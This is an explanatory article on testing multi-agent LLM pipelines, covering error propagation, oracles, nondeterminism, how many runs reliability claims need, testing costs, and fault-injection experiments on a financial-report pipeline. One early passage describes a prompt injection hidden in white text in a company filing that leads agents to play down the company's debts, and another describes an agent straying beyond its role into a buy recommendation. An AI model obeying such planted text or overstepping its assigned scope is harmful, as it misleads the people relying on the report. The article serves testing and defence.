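# Testing Pipelines of LLM Agents: How Errors Travel, What Tests Cover and What They Cost

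## What an agent pipeline is and what testing one involves

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and writes text in reply. An agent is a large language model given a role, instructions and sometimes tools, such as web search or database queries. A larger program calls the agent to do one part of a task. An agent pipeline is a series of agents that run in sequence, each taking the previous agent's output as its input. An agent's position in the sequence is called a stage, and passing its output to the next agent is called a handoff.

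Developers build pipelines for document review, data processing and other work that splits into steps, often with frameworks such as LangGraph, AutoGen or CrewAI. A single line of code can join three agents, but finding out whether the result works is much harder, partly because each agent passes its mistakes to the next.

### A four-stage example

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a pipeline that writes short financial reports. A researcher agent extracts exact figures from a company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An analyst computes year-on-year changes and ratios from those figures. A writer turns the results into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the narrative for internal consistency and approves it.

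Only the researcher has the filing. The analyst receives the researcher's text, with no page references or confidence scores. The writer receives the analyst's text, and the reviewer receives the writer's. If the report gives revenue for both years, the reviewer can recompute the percentage change, but it can't check either figure against the filing.

Other pipelines pass on more. According to the documentation for Microsoft's Agent Framework, each agent by default receives the previous agent's full conversation, including both the messages that agent received and its reply. A setting limits this to the reply. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models a chain in which every agent receives the original prompt and all earlier outputs. The extra context gives a later agent a chance to notice a discrepancy, but it also includes any bad text that entered earlier. Two pipelines with identical diagrams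 can differ in how much they pass on, so a tester has to check the configuration.

The user may see very little of the pipeline's intermediate work. By default, the Python version of Microsoft's framework shows only the last agent's output. In one of Microsoft's samples, a writer agent composes an advertising line for an electric bicycle and a reviewer agent comments on it, but the program prints only the comment.

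### Fixed order and order chosen by a model

In the financial pipeline, the program fixes the order, so every run goes from researcher to analyst to writer to reviewer. In *Building effective agents*, Anthropic calls such systems workflows because code written in advance determines the path, and reserves "agent" for systems in which a model directs its own process. Singh and Pawar, like Microsoft, also use "agent" for the members of a fixed chain, and this wider usage is more common in work on pipelines.

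When agents run in a fixed order, a later agent cannot send work back to an earlier one. Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) gives the example of a researcher, a writer and an editor, where the writer cannot ask the researcher for another source. The developer can add a rule in code that returns the draft to the researcher whenever it lacks sources. Alternatively, the framework can give the writer a tool whose description reads roughly "need additional research", and the writer's model decides whether to call it. Microsoft uses the word "handoff" only for this tool-based arrangement, although the term generally covers any output passing from one agent to the next. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an even looser design, in which a "selector" model picks the next agent in every round.

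The difference matters for testing because a fixed sequence has only one path through the agents. If the writer can return work to the researcher, the two can pass a draft back and forth any number of times unless the developer sets a limit. The tester then has to judge the choice of route as well as the text. With a fixed sequence, the tester doesn't have to judge the route, but most of the other testing work remains.

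### What can travel down the chain

The simplest case is an accidental error. Suppose a filing gives revenue of $412 million, against $415 million the year before, and the researcher swaps two digits and reports $421 million. The analyst divides correctly and finds growth of 1.4 percent, when revenue actually fell 0.7 percent. The writer then describes a company returning to growth. Singh and Pawar emphasise that such errors can spread without an attacker, because every later agent can follow its instructions faithfully and still pass the error on.

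A prompt injection is text that someone deliberately places in an agent's input and that the agent treats as an instruction from its operator or user. The same filing might contain, in white type on a white page, an instruction for automated readers to describe the company's debts as modest. The researcher copies the instruction into its notes along with the figures, the analyst passes it on, and the writer, which never opened the filing, plays down the debts.

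Agents can also stray outside their roles without a false figure or an attacker. The analyst, whose job is to compute changes, might add that the shares look cheap, and the writer might turn that remark into a recommendation to buy. Hui and colleagues call this "objective deviation", meaning output that goes beyond the agent's assigned scope. A check that compared every number in the report with the filing would catch the swapped digits but miss the hidden sentence and the recommendation, because neither involves a wrong number.

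### The terms that testers use

An end-to-end test runs the whole pipeline and checks only the final output. For the financial pipeline, the tester feeds in a filing and checks the approved report. A component test runs one agent alone on inputs the tester supplies. For instance, the tester might give the analyst a hand-made table and check the percentages it returns.

In both cases something has to decide whether the output is right. Testers call it the oracle, and it may be a rule, a known answer, a person or another model. Singh and Pawar used two oracles. One was a simple program that compared the numbers in each agent's text with reference values, allowing a difference of 1 percent. The other was OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompted to act as a forensic auditor and given no reference values. It could therefore flag only figures that looked implausible, and a cost figure that is 13 percent too high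 can look ordinary for a large company.

Coverage is the share of items on a stated list that the tests exercise, so it depends heavily on what is listed. One run gives 100 percent coverage if the list contains only the four agents and the three handoffs between them, but almost none if it contains the situations the pipeline may have to handle, such as a restated account, a missing year or figures in two currencies. In conventional software, the lines and branches of the code provide a ready-made list. For agents, as Hui and colleagues point out, the only specification is often loose prose scattered over prompts, agent descriptions, comments and configuration files, so someone has to write the list first.

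A trace is the ordered record of messages, model calls and tool calls in one run. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested chains of a planner, an executor and a critic on multiple-choice questions. The study scored only the final answer for some chains and recorded the answer at every stage for others. Barrak used the stage records to count repairs, where an agent corrected a wrong answer from an earlier agent, and harms, where an agent replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Both occurred, so a correct final answer does not prove that every stage worked. The method requires knowing the right answer to each question, and Barrak notes that a pipeline in use would need substitutes such as unit tests or verifier agents. Traces are also used in failure attribution, the search for the agent and the step that caused a failed run.

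Testers and developers also intervene in the chain:

- A gate is a check at a handoff that can stop or correct a message before the next agent reads it. Anthropic's example is a check on an outline before a model writes the document from it.
- Fault injection means putting a known error into a running system on purpose to see what follows, for example by changing 412 to 421 in the researcher's output.
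- A contract is a statement of what an agent may assume about its input and must guarantee about its output. The analyst's contract might let it assume that every figure carries a year and a currency, and require it to name the two figures behind each percentage.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it converts the scores into probabilities:

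pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which controls how spread out the probabilities are. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent with four candidate next tokens, each standing for an action, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, looking up the order has a probability of 0.637, escalating the case 0.202, asking for clarification 0.142 and denying the request 0.019. If the software draws at random from these probabilities, about one run in five escalates the case. The probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at a temperature of 2.

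Each token the model draws is added to the text it uses to compute the next one, so one different draw can change everything after it. In a pipeline, the change can also affect the next agent's input. The analyst may receive different text in the second run than in the first, even though the tester submitted the same filing.

Testers often set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the highest-scoring token. This removes the random draw but does not guarantee identical runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, reports that a large open model from the Qwen family gave 80 different answers when asked the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

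This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. The scores for one request therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation and notes that the differences can change which token is chosen when the top two scores are close. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that write out long reasoning before answering, small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy.

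Thinking Machines fixed this by replacing the routines responsible with versions whose results do not depend on batch size, and all 1,000 answers then came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the repeatable setup took 42 seconds to do work that the standard one finished in 26. A team that rents its model through a commercial service usually cannot control these routines. Some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of zero, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual ability. The setting is still worth using where it is available, because the remaining variation mostly affects cases in which two continuations are nearly tied.

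Variation also comes from outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal list web pages that change, databases that update, tools that time out and providers that replace a model with a new version. A tester can remove some of this variation by replaying recorded tool outputs. Because some remains, one successful run shows only that the pipeline can handle that filing. Estimating how often it succeeds requires repeated runs, and the number needed grows quickly.

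### When the tests pass and the report is wrong

In the swapped-digits example, the analyst divided correctly, the writer described the result accurately and the reviewer found no contradiction. Those three agents would pass component tests, and should. The researcher might pass too if it swaps digits in only one filing in fifty and the tester tried ten.

Component tests can also miss failures because of the inputs the tester chooses. A tester writing a table for the analyst will probably make it tidy, with a year and a unit on every line. The real researcher's output may mix thousands with millions, leave out a year, or start with an apology for a page it could not read. A component test on the tidy table doesn't show how the analyst handles these problems. Hui and colleagues observe that developers tend to write only one or two test cases, aimed at a system's main function, which leaves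 most such inputs untested.

End-to-end tests use the messages that agents actually send each other, but they check the final result, where an error can be hardest to recognise. Singh and Pawar illustrate this with a wrong figure for Boeing's cost of goods sold, $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3 percent increase from it. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply-chain disruption, so the false figure now has an explanation. The reviewer approves the report as well structured. This is a silent failure, a run that ends normally with a wrong result and no error signal. In one of their experiments, more than half of the planted errors survived to the end when nothing checked the handoffs.

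A poorly chosen oracle can even give faulty reports higher scores. Singh and Pawar also had reports scored from 1 to 5 for internal consistency, without reference to the true figures. Reports from a pipeline with a check only at the end averaged 4.44, while those from a pipeline with gates at every handoff averaged 3.93, although far fewer of the gated reports contained a planted error. The gates had removed wrong numbers, but later agents often failed to put in the right ones, and the gaps lowered the score.

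## Calculations of how many cases, runs and dollars full testing would take

Simple arithmetic shows why it is impractical to prevent such failures by testing everything the pipeline might encounter, and how much testers can learn from a limited number of runs.

### Counting the cases

Suppose the developer of the financial pipeline adds an agent at the start that downloads the filing and another at the end that formats the report, which makes six stages. The tester sorts each stage's input into five conditions: correct, incomplete, wrong, malformed, or carrying a planted instruction. If any condition at one stage can occur with any condition at the others, the number of combinations is

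5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 5⁶ = 15,625.

The four-stage version has only 625, because each new stage multiplies the total by five.

These totals depend on how the tester groups the inputs. Separating wrong figures, wrong years and wrong currencies would give seven conditions and 117,649 combinations. The agents read free text, so neither total is the real number of cases. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones don't fall into a fixed list of kinds.

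A model can also handle two inputs from the same group very differently. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names and numbers in school maths problems with slots, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. One problem asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. About 82 percent of the wrong answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model came on versions where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A tester who treated all the versions as one kind of input and tried a handful could easily have missed this.

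In an end-to-end test, the tester can choose only the first of the six inputs, so most combinations require injecting faults at one or more handoffs. Some combinations will be rare, since an analyst seldom receives a correct table after the downloader has returned an empty file. Testers can drop unlikely combinations, or choose a smaller set in which every pair of conditions appears at least once.

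Testing even a modest number of configurations leaves few runs for each. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, tested agents on 20 tasks such as booking a flight or processing a return. Combining the tasks with three levels of rewording, two levels of injected faults and two agent designs gave 240 configurations for each model, and Gupta ran each one twice. Two runs each are enough to compare averages across many configurations, which was the purpose, but they give little information about any single one. An agent that fails 70 percent of the time in one configuration still has a 9 percent chance of passing both runs.

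### Counting the runs

Let p be the probability that the pipeline fails on a run. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that N independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ᴺ. The tester picks a failure rate to rule out and asks how many clean runs would be surprising at that rate, with "surprising" usually meaning a chance of 5 percent or less:

(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

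For a failure rate of 1 percent, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the tester needs 299 clean runs. For 0.1 percent, the tester needs 2,995. When p is small, 3/p gives nearly the same result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also arrives at 299 for tests meant to draw harmful output from a model, and credits the underlying bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

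The 95 percent confidence describes the test procedure. A pipeline that fails at least 1 percent of the time will produce 299 clean runs in a row at most 5 percent of the time. This does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the pipeline's failure rate is below 1 percent. That probability would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe before the runs.

Each failure during the test raises the number of runs needed to support the same claim, to 473 with one failure and 628 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026) has a similar table for software that controls a simulated robot. Ruling out a 5 percent failure rate at 90 percent confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. The tester should set the number of runs and permitted failures in advance, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad pipeline extra chances to pass.

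Many teams would accept a pipeline that fails fairly often, as long as it meets a minimum pass rate. Even a few dozen runs may not show whether it does, so *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. In one example, the required pass rate is 85 percent and the agent passes 90 percent of its runs. The verdict is inconclusive after 50 runs and again after 100, because the data are still compatible with a true rate below 85 percent, and it is a pass after 200.

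Checking whether a new version is worse than the old one also takes many runs. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per test scenario for an agent that passes about 95 percent of the time. For one that passes 90 percent of the time, Bhardwaj's formula gives 190 runs.

### What the formula assumes

The clean-run formula assumes that runs are independent and equally likely to fail. Bhardwaj lists several ways this assumption can fail. If the provider stores answers and returns the same one for identical requests, 299 runs may provide little more information than one. If the provider updates the model halfway through the test, the results describe two different systems. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) excludes agent workflows in which memory or tool use links one task to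 the next, because they need a different kind of model. A pipeline that keeps notes between filings is one such workflow. Clearing the notes before each run brings the runs closer to independent, but the pipeline tested then differs from the one in use.

The formula also requires test inputs to come from the same mix as real ones. Running one filing 299 times supports a claim about that filing only. Even 299 filings drawn at random from the firm's usual work show only the average failure rate, which can hide a serious fault. Suppose one filing in 200 contains restated accounts, and the pipeline gets all of these wrong and all the others right. Its overall failure rate is 0.5 percent, which meets a 1 percent limit, and it has a 22 percent chance of processing 299 random filings without a failure.

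A tester looking for faults would deliberately include restated accounts. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes this from testing to assess reliability. Representative inputs may reveal fewer new faults, but they are better evidence of how the system will perform in its intended use. The pass rate on deliberately awkward filings can't be used as an estimate of the pass rate on ordinary ones.

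Finally, the formula assumes that the oracle judges every report correctly. If the oracle misses half of all bad reports, 299 apparently clean runs rule out only a failure rate of 2 percent, and ruling out 1 percent takes 598 runs. If the oracle wrongly rejects one good report in a hundred, 299 runs produce about three false alarms, and someone has to investigate each one. Bhardwaj recommends rule-based checks wherever possible, since a model used as a judge mixes its own errors with the agent's.

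### Putting a price on the runs

Suppose each of the six agents reads 5,000 tokens and writes 1,000, and the model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Reading and writing then cost $0.02 each, so a stage costs $0.04 and a complete run costs $0.24. The totals below are calculated from these assumed prices. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives list prices of $5 and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which would raise every dollar total by a quarter.

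| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost for one combination | Cost for all 15,625 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $7 | $109,000 |
| 1% | 299 | $72 | $1.12 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $719 | $11.2 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $7,189 | $112 million |

The tester's claim determines which column applies. Claiming that the average failure rate on ordinary filings is below 1 percent takes 299 runs and costs about $72. Making that claim separately for every combination takes 4.67 million runs. Even then, if every combination failed exactly 1 percent of the time, roughly 770 of them would wrongly pass because their 299 runs were all clean by luck.

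In the example, each agent's input stays at 5,000 tokens. If each agent also receives everything the earlier agents wrote, the six stages together use another 15,000 input tokens and the cost of a run rises from $0.24 to $0.30. Caching can reduce this cost, because text that the provider has already stored is listed at a tenth of the normal input price for Opus 4.7.

Published evaluations suggest that $0.24 is low for agents that use tools, because they call the model many times per task. Running one agent on the 300 tasks of *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, cost $386 ($1.29 per task) with Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5.5 and $166 ($0.55 per task) with OpenAI's Codex running GPT 6.1 Sol. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), evaluating one agent on eight benchmarks costs a median of about $800. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues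 (2026) collected costs from a public leaderboard for software agents and found that one pass over a benchmark cost between $64 and $2,270, depending on the benchmark and the model.

Bhardwaj estimates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 every time a team checks a change, for complex agents at $5 to $15 per run. In Bhardwaj's own experiments, 100 runs cost an average of $0.29, because the agents averaged only 106 to 561 tokens per run. Because the price of a run varies so much, a team needs to measure the cost of a few of its own runs before it budgets for hundreds.

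Runs also take time. *Video2World* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build interactive scenes from video, reports about $9,700 in costs and 1,044 hours of agent time for nine methods on 222 examples. That is about half an hour per attempt, so 299 attempts would take more than six days if run one after another. Running them in parallel would take less time but wouldn't reduce the cost.

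Someone or something must then judge the outputs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation*, Huang, Chew and colleagues (2025) had 20 model configurations score how well software tests covered a list of requirements, and compared the scores with those of experienced engineers. The cost ranged from $0.45 to $78.96 per 1,000 judgements. Some models returned unusable answers and had to be run again, which raised the cost by as much as 18 percent. The most expensive configuration was no more accurate than GPT-4o Mini, which cost $1.01 per 1,000.

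At Huang and colleagues' prices, judging the final report in all 4.67 million runs would cost between about $2,100 and $369,000. If the most expensive judge checked all six stages, it would cost $2.2 million, about twice as much as the runs themselves. These totals are rough because the cost also depends on the length of the text. In the coding-agent runs of *WebArena-Pro*, judging cost less than $4 per 300 tasks, a small part of the total cost.

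Human review is much more expensive. If an accountant needs ten minutes to check a report, 299 reports take about 50 hours. All 4.67 million would take about 390 working years. Most testers therefore have people check a sample and use rules or models for the rest.

These costs recur because test results apply only to the version tested. A new model or a changed prompt may alter the failure rate at any stage, and earlier clean runs can't rule this out. A team that changes something every week and repeats the 299 runs each time spends about $3,700 a year, excluding the cost of judging. Repeating the full grid every week would cost $58 million a year.

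### Multiplying the success rates of the stages

A team may instead try to work out the pipeline's reliability from the reliability of its agents. Kumar, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForge*, a system of five agents for fixing software bugs, use the product rule. If stage i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that one pass through n stages succeeds is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

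A pipeline of six stages that each succeed 95 percent of the time succeeds 0.95⁶, or 73.5 percent, of the time. To reach 95 percent overall, each stage would need to succeed 99.15 percent of the time. Kumar and colleagues also use this multiplication rule to decide when dividing a task is worthwhile. The pipeline with 95 percent stages would succeed more often than a single agent with a 70 percent success rate, but less often than one with an 80 percent rate. Dividing the task helps only if the narrower tasks make each agent reliable enough to outweigh the added risk of failure from extra stages.

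The 73.5 percent figure assumes that errors at different stages are independent. In practice, a badly scanned filing may confuse several agents at once. If all six agents failed on the same 5 percent of filings, 95 percent of runs would be free of errors, compared with 70 percent if each agent failed on a different 5 percent. The product rule's answer is near the bottom of this range, so a pipeline whose failures overlap can do considerably better than the rule predicts.

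The rule doesn't require assuming that the stages are independent if each stage's success rate is measured on runs in which all the earlier stages were correct. Component tests on tidy, hand-made inputs don't measure that rate, and multiplying the rates carries any overestimate into the result for the whole pipeline.

The other assumption is that nothing repairs an error. With repairs of the kind Barrak counted, the share of correct final outputs can exceed the share of runs in which every stage was correct. AgentForge has a repair loop that runs one agent's code against another agent's tests and, when a test fails, gives a debugging agent up to three attempts to fix the code. The formula covers a single pass without this loop. It gives a useful first estimate, but the team still has to run the whole pipeline to learn how often it succeeds.

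### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate that the tester wants to rule out. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, or $72,000 at $0.24 per run. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million runs, which would cost $2.4 million at the same price.

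In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that safety-critical software needs. By the clean-run formula, ruling out a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of failure-free operation, or more than 340,000 years on one machine.

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, calculates how far a clean result, meaning one without failures, should shift belief from a given failure rate towards half that rate. When the higher rate is 1 percent, 138 clean trials are enough to halve its odds against the lower rate. When it is 0.1 percent, 520 clean trials multiply those odds by only 0.77. If a team can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean result can halve the odds only when the higher rate is above about 0.0014 percent. Below that, Kaur argues, the team needs another kind of evidence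 rather than a larger test set.

Kaur's proof and the clean-run formula both assume that trials are approximately independent and scored in a fixed way. A team can therefore reduce the number of runs it needs by changing the scoring. An oracle that also counts near misses, such as a wrong figure that a later agent happened to remove, records more events, so the team needs fewer runs to estimate how often they occur. The team must then show how near misses relate to the failures it cares about.

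Another option is to test more heavily where failures are most likely. Kim and colleagues first drew values evenly for the slots in their maths problems. They noted which values led to wrong answers, drew those more often in the next round, and repeated the process. To avoid overestimating the failure rate, they gave each failure less weight the more the method had favoured its values. For the same precision, even sampling needed up to 156 times as many model calls as this method, but only 3.7 times as many in one of the other settings.

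The method needs examples of failures before it can direct tests to where more are likely, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few. They also knew every value that could go into a slot and the correct answer to every problem. Testers of a pipeline that reads company filings would have neither a full list of possible inputs nor a correct answer for each one, and Kim and colleagues did not test the method on agents. The method could still help a team that can describe some inputs by a short list of features, such as currency, page count and whether the accounts are restated.

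### Stopping tests early

When the aim is to detect a large drop in quality, a tester can save runs by checking results as they arrive. Bhardwaj does this with Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the tester wants to tell a pass rate of 90 percent from one of 80 percent, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 10 percent chance of missing the drop. The score starts at zero. Each pass lowers it by ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.118, and each failure raises it by ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693. The agent passes if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. The test ends after 20 straight passes or five straight failures from the start. Each failure adds about six to the number of passes the agent needs.

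In Bhardwaj's experiments, this kind of test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, or 78 percent fewer. The agents handled shopping, customer support and programming tasks, using four models. But every run passed, so the test always stopped at the same point, which the chosen settings determined. For an agent with a true pass rate of 90 percent, Bhardwaj calculates an average of 52 runs, about half the fixed number. No agent got worse during the experiments, so they don't show how often the test would catch a real drop in performance.

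Bhardwaj reports a 100 percent saving for a fuller version that analyses recorded traces and makes no new runs. Recorded traces can show whether the old version broke a rule or left a tool unused, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that checking a new version for regressions requires running it. Another part of the system compares features of each run, such as its length and the structure of its steps. It detected changes in 86 percent of cases in which the pass rate stayed the same. A change in these features may be a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't mean that the output got worse.

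Other stopping rules also have conditions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian method, which updates an estimate after each result. It requires the tester to present the test items in random order, because if the easy filings all came first, the test might stop before it reached the hard ones. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that users must decide how large a difference in performance they will accept, which often takes statistical expertise or knowledge of the field.

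No stopping rule can reduce the 299 clean runs needed to rule out a 1 percent failure rate at 95 percent confidence. If a rule accepted pipelines after 200 clean runs, a pipeline that fails 1 percent of the time would have at least a 13 percent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of being accepted, above the permitted 5 percent. The tester can therefore stop before 299 runs only to reject a pipeline that is clearly failing.

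Shi and colleagues save money by stopping an agent's run once the result looks predictable. In one example, an agent fixed a bug at step 23 and then took 22 more steps to test its work. Their system learns from earlier runs by other agents whose results are known, and estimates the chances of success and failure after every step. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, it stopped about 35 percent of runs early and cut total steps by 26 percent. Its predictions for the stopped runs were right 95 percent of the time, and an agent's measured success rate changed by 1.1 percentage points on average. A less cautious setting cut 63 percent of the steps but changed the success rate by 4.1 points.

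A one-point error hardly matters when a team compares agents that solve 60 and 70 percent of problems, and on SWE-bench Verified the ranking of the 16 agents stayed almost the same. It matters much more for a pipeline that is supposed to fail less than 1 percent of the time. If the system stops 35 percent of runs early and predicts the wrong result for 5 percent of those, it would record the wrong result in about 1.7 percent of all runs, more than the failure rate the team is trying to rule out.

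## Experiments that plant a factual error at the first stage

To use the product rule, a team needs failure rates that it can get only by running a pipeline. Some of these can be measured by fault injection, in which the tester plants a wrong fact in the first agent's output and looks for it at every later stage. Because the tester knows which fact is wrong, the results are much easier to judge than free text in general. The experiment estimates how often an error survives once it is in the pipeline, but not how often the first agent makes one.

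### 346 altered figures in a financial pipeline

Singh and Pawar ran this kind of experiment on their pipeline of four agents, a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They used FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about company filings with expert answers. They dropped ten questions that produced no numbers to alter and had a model rewrite the other 140 as longer requests for analysis. After the researcher finished, a program altered two or three figures per question in its text, 346 in all, before the analyst read it. The program changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points, and left years unchanged.

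Boeing's false cost figure of $71.2 billion becomes harder to check as it moves through the pipeline. In the researcher's text, it is a single number that anyone with the filing can look up. To check the 8.3 percent increase that the analyst derives from it, a reader must find two years' figures and redo the division. (The example's numbers imply that the previous year's cost was about $65.7 billion, so the true figure of $63.1 billion was a fall of 4 percent.) The writer's explanation, supply-chain trouble, contains no number to check. If the writer had kept the 8.3 percent and left out the $71.2 billion, the report would still be wrong, but a search for the false figure would not reveal the error.

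The Boeing figure is off by 12.8 percent, a smaller error than in any dollar amount in the experiment, so it is an illustration and not one of the 346. To measure the effect across all 346, Singh and Pawar checked every agent's text with both the GPT-4o judge, which had no reference values, and the program that compared numbers with known values.

| Text checked | GPT-4o judge | Number-matching program | At least one of the two |
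|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the fall came at the first handoff, where raw figures became ratios and growth rates. The reviewer's stage made little difference, and the program caught slightly more there than in the writer's text. Singh and Pawar's own figures show that the two checks together caught 97.7 percent of the 346 planted errors at the first stage and missed about eight, which contradicts their claim that every error was detectable there. Their records do show that at least one check caught each error at one or more of the four stages.

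In a second experiment, Singh and Pawar tested whether a better model would solve the problem. They gave the researcher's altered text to four other models, again without the filing. Detection rates ranged from 51.4 percent for Meta's Llama 3 70B to 87.0 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. Three of the four models caught at least 95 percent of the altered percentages, but detection of altered dollar amounts, where a wrong figure more often looks plausible, ranged from 49 to 86 percent. Singh and Pawar project that the Qwen model would catch only 60 to 65 percent of the errors in the reviewer's text, but they extrapolated this from the decline measured elsewhere and did not test it.

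They also report no false-alarm rate for any of these models. A judge told to act as a forensic auditor might also flag a large share of correct figures, and one that flagged everything would score 100 percent. The fall from 72.0 to 50.9 percent is still informative, because the judge and its instructions stayed the same. But the 72.0 percent alone is weak evidence of how useful the judge would be to a team that has to investigate each flag.

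### Undetected errors and errors that had gone

Both checks missed 82 of the 346 figures, or 23.7 percent, and Singh and Pawar describe these as surviving undetected. But the writer has a word limit and cannot include everything the analyst supplied, so some planted figures must have dropped out, and neither check can flag a figure that is no longer in the text.

A third experiment indicates how many planted errors disappear on their own. It used a pipeline running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a program searched each agent's text for the planted values, allowing a difference of 2 percent. With no checks at any handoff, the program found 96.8 percent of the values in the researcher's text, 92.2 percent in the analyst's, 65.9 percent in the writer's and 60.7 percent in the reviewer's. (The first number is below 100 because the program missed values whose units didn't match, such as 71200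 in the log and $71.2B in the text.) Nearly four in ten planted values were therefore missing from the reviewer's text, and most of those had disappeared at the writing stage.

The first experiment used a different model, and Singh and Pawar give no such count for it. Some of its 82 "undetected" errors were probably absent. The falling detection rates combine errors that became harder to recognise with errors that were no longer there. Dividing the number of errors caught at each stage by the number still present would separate the two effects.

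The search for planted values, by contrast, can undercount errors. It finds "$71.2 billion" but would miss the false 8.3 percent that the analyst derived from it. A report can drop the planted figure but keep errors derived from it, so 60.7 percent may underestimate the share of errors that still affected the reader.

### Gates at every handoff against one check at the end

The third experiment compared three versions of the pipeline. One had no checks, and another had a number-matching check after the reviewer. The last used the same kind of check as a gate at each of the three handoffs, and each gate attached a note giving the next agent the correct value.

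| | No check | Check at the end | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted figures in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Planted errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Internal consistency, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates had a large effect, but Singh and Pawar claim more than the experiment shows when they write that "When you verify matters more than whether you verify". The end check could find wrong figures but could not correct them, because no agent came after it. It would have left 60 percent of the errors in place even if it had found them all. The gates ran earlier and could also pass on corrections. A fair test of timing would let the end check send the report back to the writer with a list of wrong figures, which Singh and Pawar did not try.

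If the end check changed nothing in the reports, the gap between 60.7 and 58.4 percent comes from ordinary variation between runs. So does the 0.28 difference in consistency between the pipeline with no check, which scored 4.16, and the one with the end check, which has identical agents and scored 4.44. The gated pipeline scored only 0.23 below the one with no check, so the gates could reduce consistency by less than the 0.51 that Singh and Pawar report.

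The gates also relied on reference material that a working system would lack. They were the same kind of matcher as the program in the first experiment, which compared figures with the benchmark's answers, passages of evidence from the filings, and the researcher's text from before the alteration. A firm that runs the pipeline on a new filing has only the filing. It could check that each number appears there, but a long filing contains thousands of numbers, and last year's revenue reported as this year's would pass. The low false-alarm rate (one of 266 interventions) also depends on the reference material.

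In 87 of the 266 cases, the wrong figure disappeared but the correct one, which the gate had attached, never replaced it. Singh and Pawar suggest two fixes but tested neither. One is to put the correct value directly into the agent's working text. The other is to hand over typed fields with citations instead of free text, which might prevent some of these errors from getting lost in prose.

### Where to place a gate

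The first gate flagged 75.4 percent of the planted figures, the second 51.7 percent and the third 10.7 percent. Singh and Pawar treat the remainders as the chances of escaping each gate and multiply them:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106.

They compare this 10.6 percent with the 16.2 percent of figures left in the final reports, and attribute the gap to rounding and unit changes that the gates could not match. But the product predicts the share of figures that get past all three gates, not the share left in the final reports. The share that got past all three was 23.1 percent, more than twice the prediction.

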